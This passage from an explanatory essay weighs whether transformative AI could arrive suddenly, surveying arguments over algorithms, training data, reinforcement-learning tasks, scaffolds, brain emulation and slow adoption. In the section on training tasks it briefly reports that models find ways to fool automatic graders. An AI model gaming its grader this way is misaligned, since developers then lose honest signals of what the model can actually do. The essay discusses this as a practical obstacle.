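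AlphaZero doesn't support a very short stretch either, according to the same comment. Programs of this type moved up by roughly two to four standard deviations among human Go players for each tenfold increase in computing power. (A standard deviation measures how widely players typically differ from the average.) A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the middle of the field, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. Covering the 5.5 between them takes an increase of between

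$$10^{5.5/4} \approx 24 \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{5.5/2} \approx 560$$

or 30-fold to 300-fold in the comment's rounder figures. For AI that matches top human experts, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole distance, the increase would be about 38,000-fold.

How long this takes depends on how much compute the developer starts with. A company that already runs the crude version on one of the world's largest clusters has to wait for more chips or better algorithms. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, gaining a factor of 38,000 takes a little over four years. But a team that has been working with ten chips could gain a factor of 30,000, close to the 38,000 needed, by moving to a data centre with 300,000 chips.

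Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will try the crude version at large scale early on. The commenter thinks someone will, because it would already be useful. Byrnes thinks it will be so unimpressive beside language models that few people will bother. The commenter's view seems more likely for a method that clearly improves with more computing power, since companies with enormous clusters are looking for ways to use them. It is less convincing for a method that does nothing interesting until its design is nearly right.

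### Secret sauce and missing gear

The last idea could be smaller than the one Byrnes has in mind. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki, distinguishes a "secret sauce" (a major conceptual breakthrough) from a "missing gear" (a small part that makes the rest of the machine work much better).

The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few simple gears may make up 2% of a machine's mass but account for far more than 2% of its performance. A child who grows up without human contact, for example, has a normal brain but can't do most of what other people do, because the child lacks language and culture. The page also quotes Wei Dai, who noted that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like a typical professor's, though he was far more able. A similar improvement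 in AI might then take only a few design changes, and a small project could find them first through luck or slightly greater talent.

The von Neumann comparison is weaker than it looks. Human ability varies more or less continuously, with many people between the typical professor and von Neumann. If changes to an AI design work the same way, developers will find partial improvements before they find the whole set.

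A secret sauce and a missing gear also leave different surpluses. If researchers need decades to find the sauce, chips will have become much cheaper by then. A gear could cause a jump after a short wait, because the surplus is the rest of the machine, which developers have already built. A gear is also easier for rivals to copy, because companies with nearly complete systems need to add only one part once they hear about it. Its discoverer may therefore not stay ahead for long. Yudkowsky replies that even a seven-day lead could be decisive if the leading AI improves itself fast enough in that time.

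One answer in the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* suggests that the crucial ability might be learning how to learn, since a small initial difference in it would compound. If one system gets 1% better each week and another 2%, the first improves about 13-fold in five years and the second about 170-fold. But this gap opens gradually, and anyone who tests both systems along the way can see it.

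An AI's usefulness can also jump when no ingredient is missing. *Missing gear for intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate some part of it at 35. Ability rises smoothly in this example, but the first project to reach 35 might still pull away from its competitors.

### The case for gradual progress

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known reply to all these arguments. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the world would already have enormous effects.

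Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in normal times. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of extraordinary growth before the fastest changes begin. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the two men's later debate.

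Competition is the main reason to expect the worse version to matter. Suppose a developer can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much for an AI that would only transform the economy, and then earned extraordinary profits for six months.

People who expect a jump often cite human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for that kind of usefulness, so usefulness could change abruptly when the brain changed for other reasons. AI developers, he argues, aim at usefulness all the time and should find the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky objects that whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change in brain design did add a huge range of abilities,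 so such changes must exist. Both can be right, because the human case shows that a small change can have a very large effect, but not that people searching for that effect would miss everything in between.

AI Impacts extends the economic argument to thresholds. If a gun firing bullets at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as one firing just under that speed, gun makers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make it. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would get little more for their money than before. This argument holds if the makers know where the threshold is. When the missing ingredient is an idea, developers may not know, and then nobody spends the extra money in advance.

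AI Impacts also considers the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It replies that people have invented many simple things, but jumps worth more than ten years of progress have been rare. The group would find this argument for a sudden arrival compelling if it saw strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause such jumps.

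A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the two worlds gave a similar reply, expecting a new idea to start as a poor version that improves existing methods a little, followed by better ones. Developers also test ideas on small models first, which spreads the gains out, but they do their largest training runs only occasionally, which can bunch the gains together again. The commenter put about 10% on a big algorithmic breakthrough that, within about a month, leads to very powerful AI from a starting point well below it. They put about another 40% on very powerful AI emerging while a method less than a year old was making progress substantially faster for a while, though they were quite uncertain about this second figure. Together, the figures give about even odds that a recent idea plays a large part in the final approach, so the commenter's gradualism is milder than the first part of the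 reply suggests.

### Reasoning models as a test case

The same commenter gave reasoning models as a recent example. These language models are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and it did far better than the earlier GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more computing power in training.

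The development of reasoning models resembles, on a small scale, the case where an idea comes last. Researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, could greatly improve the reasoning of language models. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, earlier attempts to improve reasoning with methods such as tree search, which explores many possible next steps, had only modest success. Developers already had the chips and capable language models when they found a version of reinforcement learning that worked well.

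That version was also cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement-learning stage of its own reasoning model. A richer developer willing to spend $1 billion could therefore scale up that stage a thousandfold without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yet the commenter considered the change very continuous, even though it was arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the period. OpenAI had some kind of prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1. The idea did not take AI from well below human level to far above it in one step.

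People who knew about the prototype therefore had about ten months' more warning than most of the public. So a new idea can bring fairly smooth progress inside a company and still surprise people outside it.

Developers could scale up the next such idea faster. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the chips, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model as large as a human brain.

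Alexander also estimates how soon a comparable idea might come, using a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If an event last happened *t* years ago, the rule puts the chance of waiting more than another *x* years at

$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t + x}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI beyond those two dates, so these figures show little more than that the wait could be short.

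Alexander, however, expects laboratories to turn to new methods only when language models stop improving. They would then try the proposals they already have, and progress would continue from where it left off at about the same rate rather than jump.

### What each side would have to show

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have weaker predecessors, but doubts that they will matter much. An engine missing one essential part doesn't run at all. Similarly, an AI built on 19 of 20 crucial insights might have far less than 95% of the final system's ability, and hardly any of its effect on the world.

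Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out. If they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations the difference is enormous:

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045 \qquad 1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

A tiny change in design separates a pile of uranium that does almost nothing from one that releases a great deal of energy. AI that improves itself might have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to a smaller one and above which it leads to a larger one. Still, the people building the pile can measure how many further fissions each fission causes and see that number approach 1, so they get a warning even though nobody outside the building notices anything.

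To make the case for a sudden arrival, Yudkowsky and Byrnes would need to identify an ability that stays nearly useless in crude form, even with a lot of computing power. They would also need to explain why people can't make up for its absence, as they now do for many things models can't do. The human brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but that doesn't establish either point.

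Christiano and AI Impacts argue that weaker AI will come first, but they also need to show how much earlier, since it could be five years or five days. Byrnes asks what would hold a new method back after it starts to look impressive but before it becomes superintelligent, and argues that gradualists can't keep answering that some other ingredient will be scarce. The comment under the essay does propose a specific obstacle, the slow work of making the algorithm a thousand times more efficient. This is plausible because much of AI's recent progress has come from such work, but nobody can measure the efficiency of an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

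Once researchers have a new method, they can test part of this cheaply by training versions of several sizes. If ability rises steadily from the smallest version up, rival companies have a reason to invest before the method is finished, and outsiders will probably see products based on it. If every version fails until someone gets the design right, the earlier results will look like those of any other failed project.

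## If data comes last: whether the missing examples must be gathered, made or merely read

A developer can have a good learning algorithm and plenty of chips but too few of the right training examples. How much warning other people get then depends on why the examples are missing. If someone still has to gather them, with microscopes in a laboratory or by paying experts to work through long tasks, outsiders can usually see some of the work because it is slow and involves many people.

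Perhaps models can make the missing examples themselves, by attempting problems and checking the answers. A company could then produce huge numbers of them in weeks on its own computers, without anyone outside knowing.

The examples may also already exist in a form that no current method can use, a situation known as a content overhang. A method that could read them might absorb them quickly. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is then the last ingredient, but the stored data makes the jump in capability larger.

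### Wissner-Gross's comparison of datasets and algorithms

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that data might be what usually holds AI back. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
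| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms average 18.2 years and the datasets 2.7, which agrees with the essay's "about eighteen" and "less than three". Wissner-Gross inferred that useful algorithms often go unused in old papers until someone has the data for them, and that focusing on datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times sooner.

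The two columns measure age differently. The essay dates algorithms from an early ancestor but some datasets from their latest version, so consistent dating would narrow the gap. GoogLeNet, for example, used a new variant of a 25-year-old design. Watson's dataset counts as one year old because IBM had updated it the year before, although part of it came from Wikipedia, which was then ten years old.

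Six hand-picked successes also can't show how often a good dataset existed before there was an algorithm that could use it. The essay mentions hardware only in passing. Computers improved enormously between the invention of these algorithms and their successes, so the hardware was probably recent too, like the datasets. The Atari "dataset" is really a set of games, and the program made its own examples by playing them.

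Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware for writing long compositions and passing standard exams might already exist, and that only the right datasets were missing. Language models learned to do both within a few years, but their developers needed more than data. They also used the transformer, invented in 2017, and far more computing power.

### Image recognition in 2012

ImageNet, the dataset behind GoogLeNet, took years to build. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was working on it by 2007. According to Turing Post, she first planned to pay undergraduates $10 an hour to find pictures, but they would have needed decades. Her team then let computer-vision programs choose the pictures, but gave up after a few months because a dataset made that way could only match the best algorithms of the time. Online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk eventually did much of the labelling.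 The collection contains more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *ImageNet*.

People around Li knew about the project, but many doubted that so much data would help. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a mentor who told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Few observers could recognise the dataset as a sign of what was coming.

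In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. Its general design dated from the 1980s, but its makers trained it on graphics chips developed for video games. *When Machine Vision Went Critical* gives the popular account, in which the dataset, the chips and a new version of the network together produced the breakthrough.

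AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) compares this jump with the earlier trend. If the error rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of percentage points each year, AlexNet was three years ahead. But cutting errors from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also tried two scales that give more credit for improvements at low error rates, which put AlexNet four and six years ahead. All three figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as a substantial discontinuity, but they rest on only two years of earlier results, too few to establish the trend.

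The contest also counts against the idea that data alone was missing. Other teams had the same images for two years and never got their error rate below 25%. They lacked AlexNet's combination of an old method and fast chips. Progress was quick once that combination existed. By the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, programs took at least 14 years to reach a human beginner's level, in 2012, and only three more to slightly outperform a skilled person. Anyone could follow the progress of those last three years in the contest's published results.

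### The supply of human text

Language models started with a huge stock of examples that people had already written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, 20 times the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. The 90% range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that developers would have used all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

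A shortage of text would matter a lot if better data has been driving progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it has, and that better data has had a far larger effect than most new algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this experimentally for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

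But the largest training runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, and GPT-4's training used about two million times as many. Carefully chosen text helps small models more than large ones, which can learn from messier material. The experiment also captures little of the benefit of designs that make very large training runs possible. Some designs help more as models grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites experiments in which the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

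Some of the threefold annual gain that forecasters credit to algorithms probably comes from better data, but nobody knows how much. The amount matters for forecasts because most of the data gains in the 2026 experiment came from choosing better pages from the same web archive, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

### Tasks that people have to write

Since the release of o1, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks as well as text. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and an automatic grader scores each attempt.

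Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Spent only on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them.

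Computing power is still the larger expense. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, and that the developer uses the task in five training runs:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

A bad task can therefore waste more money on computing than it cost to write. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in this argument, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also named quality as the main difficulty. Models find ways to fool the grader, and task writers need many rounds of testing to stop them.

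Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Buyers often want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. This makes it hard to stockpile tasks for much better models. When today's model never solves a task, the only way to find out whether the task is hard or broken is to pay another expert to try it.

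The first training tasks were in mathematics and programming. By early 2026, demand was growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for longer tasks. If each kind of work needs its own training tasks, AI will become capable of different kinds of work at different times, and customers will notice. Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and unlikely to produce superintelligence suddenly. A model that could learn on the job would need far fewer training tasks.

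Outsiders can see some of this work in job advertisements and partnerships with software companies. But most of the market is closed to them, and developers are building more tasks themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret.

### Data that models make and check

Models can write training data much faster than people can. The training cluster in the earlier example could write 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, so its output would match the estimated stock of usable public text in less than two years.

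The difficulty is in checking it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 3% of the time and makes 64 attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.97^{64} \approx 86\%$$

On average, about two of the 64 attempts will be correct. If the problem is to write a program that passes a reliable test, only those two will pass, and the model can improve by training on them. Now suppose the problem is to write a business plan, and the judge approves every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. It will approve about three bad plans along with the two good ones, so most of the new training data will be bad.

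This helps to explain why, according to a reader's comment on the Epoch AI article, software and other easily checked subjects dominate synthetic data, the usual name for data that models make. Without an independent check, such data mostly repeats what the model has already learned, much as Li's team found with machine-chosen pictures. It can still help others catch up using less computing power. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took only 3% as much computing power to train.

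A company that found a reliable way to check legal advice or management decisions could use spare chips to generate training data within weeks. Outsiders would see little sign of this before the company's next product. Automated researchers might also speed up the work. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from changes an automated researcher could simply test by training on different data and measuring the result.

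The commenter on the Epoch AI article doubts that this would cause an explosion. By the time AI can automate AI research, developers will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments, and the easiest improvements will be gone. But the commenter acknowledges that whenever progress seemed about to slow in the previous five years, developers found a new method or a new kind of data.

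### Reading what people have already written

A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why Bostrom's internet-reading AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was a weaker system learning to read. Another answered that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability appeared so suddenly.

Language models have largely settled this in favour of the first participant. They read much of the web while they were still far from human level, so a future system can't gain the same advantage from it. Companies' private records remain, but to use them developers need permission and money more than a new algorithm. Future systems may also learn more from text that models have already read, as Byrnes expects with the neuroscience papers. A third participant doubted that reading alone would be enough,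 because people learn practical skills by trying things and failing.

### Brain emulation and data from the physical world

Brain researchers can't download most of the data they need. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes current brain models as "severely data-constrained". According to a summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the main barrier is the need for more and better experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms".

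Researchers have had more than enough hardware to emulate the worm *C. elegans* for decades, for example, but they still have no good emulation because they lack measurements. The worm has about 300 neurons, and a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but they still don't know enough about how each neuron behaves. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes.

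Larger brains are much further away. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second. Researchers can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements, or one 700th of the requirement. The report's summary puts past growth in data collection at about fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take

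$$\frac{\log 700}{\log 5} \approx 4.1 \text{ decades}$$

Schons nevertheless thinks that a convincing mouse emulation is possible in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though the latter could take 20 to 50 years longer. The faster route is to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which researchers can study in dead tissue for as long as they like. If they learned to do this in flies and fish, existing scans of larger brains might suddenly become much more useful, which would make those scans a content overhang.

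Researchers are already producing more scans. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. By mid-October, developers had connected simulations based on it to the video games *Doom* and *Minecraft*, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

Such demonstrations are a poor guide to progress. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the researchers learned nothing about either animal, because training had filled the gaps in the data with whatever produced good walking.

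Advanced AI could speed up the analysis of brain data much more than its collection. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. More equipment would shorten the scan, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks. Even with help from superintelligent AI, the whole project would take about six months on very optimistic assumptions, and could easily take more than a year. A project of that size would be much harder to overlook than the small one in Sandberg and Bostrom's surprise scenario.

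The same analysis estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so the largest data centre of mid-2025 could run only about 15. At the 1.4-fold annual growth used earlier, the same money would buy enough hardware to run more than 1,000 times as many by the late 2040s. Slow data collection would give people decades to prepare, but it would also leave a large hardware overhang when the first emulation arrived.

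## If integration comes last: assembling working parts and putting them to use

A model that writes good legal arguments is of little use to a law firm until someone connects it to the firm's files, adds a way to check its citations, and persuades the partners to rely on it. This integration work can be technical or social, and it is what remains once chips, algorithms and data are no longer the obstacle.

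Technical integration joins existing models to tools, memory and other models until the combined system works reliably. A small team can sometimes do this in weeks, on computers it already has, without telling anyone. Social integration is adoption by firms, governments and the public. It takes contracts, training, new rules and millions of separate decisions, so it is usually slow and easy to observe. Warning time could therefore be very short if technical integration comes last, but decades long if social integration does.

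### How assembly can produce a jump

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 37% of its tasks. An engineer then adds a second copy of the model, which checks each step and catches nine mistakes in ten. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the completion rate rises sharply:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

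Customers can now hand over tasks that they previously had to supervise, even though the model hasn't improved. The gain is larger when the checker and the worker make different mistakes. Two copies of one model often share blind spots, and then the checker catches far fewer than nine in ten of the worker's mistakes.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many improvements of this kind: tools, prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, better data for a short extra round of training, and scaffolds. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around a model that passes it information, carries out its commands and determines when to stop.

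Tests of mathematics and tests of programming use different scales, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with an amount *C* gets a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need a larger amount *C′* to get the same score. Then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much computing power in training. Its gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

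| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's set of tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
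| A scaffold that searches many possible solutions (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

The last row shows how a scaffold can make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs. LATS explored up to eight levels of a problem, with five options at each level and two model calls per option, for a total of up to 80 calls instead of one. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with simple prompting.

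Most of the gains in the review were more than fivefold, and many were more than twentyfold. At the twelvefold annual growth in effective compute mentioned earlier, fivefold and twentyfold gains equal about eight and 14 months of progress, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Together, four separate tenfold gains would cover the whole factor of 10,000 in Davidson's best guess for the last stretch, but only if they multiplied and applied to every kind of work. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much the enhancements would add in combination, and most of them helped only in particular subjects. The review's figures also come from other people's experiments on models that are now several years old.

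### The same effect in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI applied this measure to reasoning models in August 2025. Its central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold, and the training probably added less than 20% to training compute. In Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer before answering. But reasoning training is more a new method than an assembly of existing parts, so a closer test of integration keeps the model the same and changes only the scaffold.

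*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only six points. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so scaffold design may not explain the whole gap.

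Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of programming agents, reports scores that do fit the prediction. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

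The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with an elaborate one across ten Chinese models. The elaborate scaffold's lead in repairing existing code shrank from about 6 points to 2.7 as Alibaba's Qwen models improved. But only the newest models consistently benefited from it when writing a whole program from scratch. Anthropic's commercial scaffold, Claude Code, raised the best Qwen model's score on that task from 42.9% to 52.3%.

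Repairs follow a familiar routine that a strong model can manage alone. Writing a large program takes planning and repeated testing, and a weak model gets lost in the scaffold's extra components. So as models improve, a good scaffold may stop helping with tasks they have mastered and start helping with tasks they have only just become able to attempt. Adding components can also lower a model's score. When Hu and colleagues added one that shortened the record of earlier work to save space, the same Qwen model's score fell by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later.

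METR, a research group that tests AI models, found no benefit from commercial scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own simpler scaffolds on time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in only 14.5%. One reason may be that companies design these products for a user who checks in from time to time, whereas the model works alone in METR's tests.

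### Tests that come before the assembly

These gains create a capability overhang, because testing a model with few tools understates what it can do once someone builds a better system around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a difficult programming test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Suppose a government required extra precautions for any model that scored above 50%. An evaluator using the standard scaffold would approve this model without those precautions, but a customer using Claude Code could exceed the threshold the same day.

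Many people could assemble the parts. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so extra training at 1% of that cost would take $500,000, and at 0.01% it would take $5,000. A good prompt or scaffold needs no extra training. An evaluator would therefore have to anticipate what thousands of companies and hobbyists might build, and may learn of a dangerous combination only after one of them has built it.

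Evaluators can also miss abilities by stopping a test too early. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In its cybersecurity tests, extra tokens used to make little difference because models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. Since November 2025, according to AISI, the newest models have been able to productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger, so tests that keep the old limits miss some of what these models can do.

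As a partial remedy, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, which means applying precautions before a model's measured abilities reach the level people consider dangerous. If evaluators expected later assembly to add a tenfold gain, they could apply the precautions at a tenth of the effective compute, or about 11 months sooner at twelvefold annual growth. The buffer's size is hard to choose, since Epoch's range for reasoning models alone ran up to a hundredfold.

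### The case for decades of adoption

A good system may go unused even after it is assembled. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products, the decision to use a product, and its spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

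Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

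People's habits are another limit. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, so the number of users is a poor measure of adoption. The survey came a month before OpenAI released o1 and doesn't measure how fast people would adopt much better systems.

Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge. An experienced clerk may know which suppliers always invoice late, or which manager has to approve an unusual payment. An AI system would have to learn this on the job, one organisation at a time, and privacy rules may stop it from applying what it learns at one hospital or bank to the next.

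Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a hospital would still have to test a perfect model, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Evidence that models are improving quickly therefore doesn't refute their argument, but evidence that hospitals, banks and factories were reorganising around AI within a few years would.

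### Factory electrification

Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. American factories first used electric motors in the mid-1880s. Steam still supplied about 80% of factory power around 1900, according to Devine (1983), and electric motors didn't reach 78% until 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why the switch took so long.

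In a steam-powered factory, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn sections of the same shafts, each driving a group of machines. This saved little because the building and the flow of work stayed the same. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

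But few owners would demolish a factory that still made money. Many waited until the 1920s, when investment in new plants was strong. For about three decades before that, manufacturing productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, had grown less than 1% a year, which adds up to at most 35% over 30 years. It then rose by 76% from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

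Electrification thus gave decades of notice and still ended in a surge, because the motor's unused potential had built up while old factories wore out. The delay from redesign alone was shorter than the 45 years from the first factory motor to 1929, though. Grid electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, so a necessary input was missing for much of that time. David and Wright also attribute part of the surge to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices, and employers had more reason to use workers efficiently.

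AI may spread faster than the electric motor did. An office doesn't need a new building to have an AI system answer its email, and a capable system could help plan any reorganisation. But many firms now use AI as early factory owners used motors, by adding it to one step of an existing process. If the large gains require firms to change who does what and who checks it, most of the benefit will come some time after they first buy AI.

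### Driverless cars in 2026

Driverless cars are a current test of this case because the parts plainly work. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

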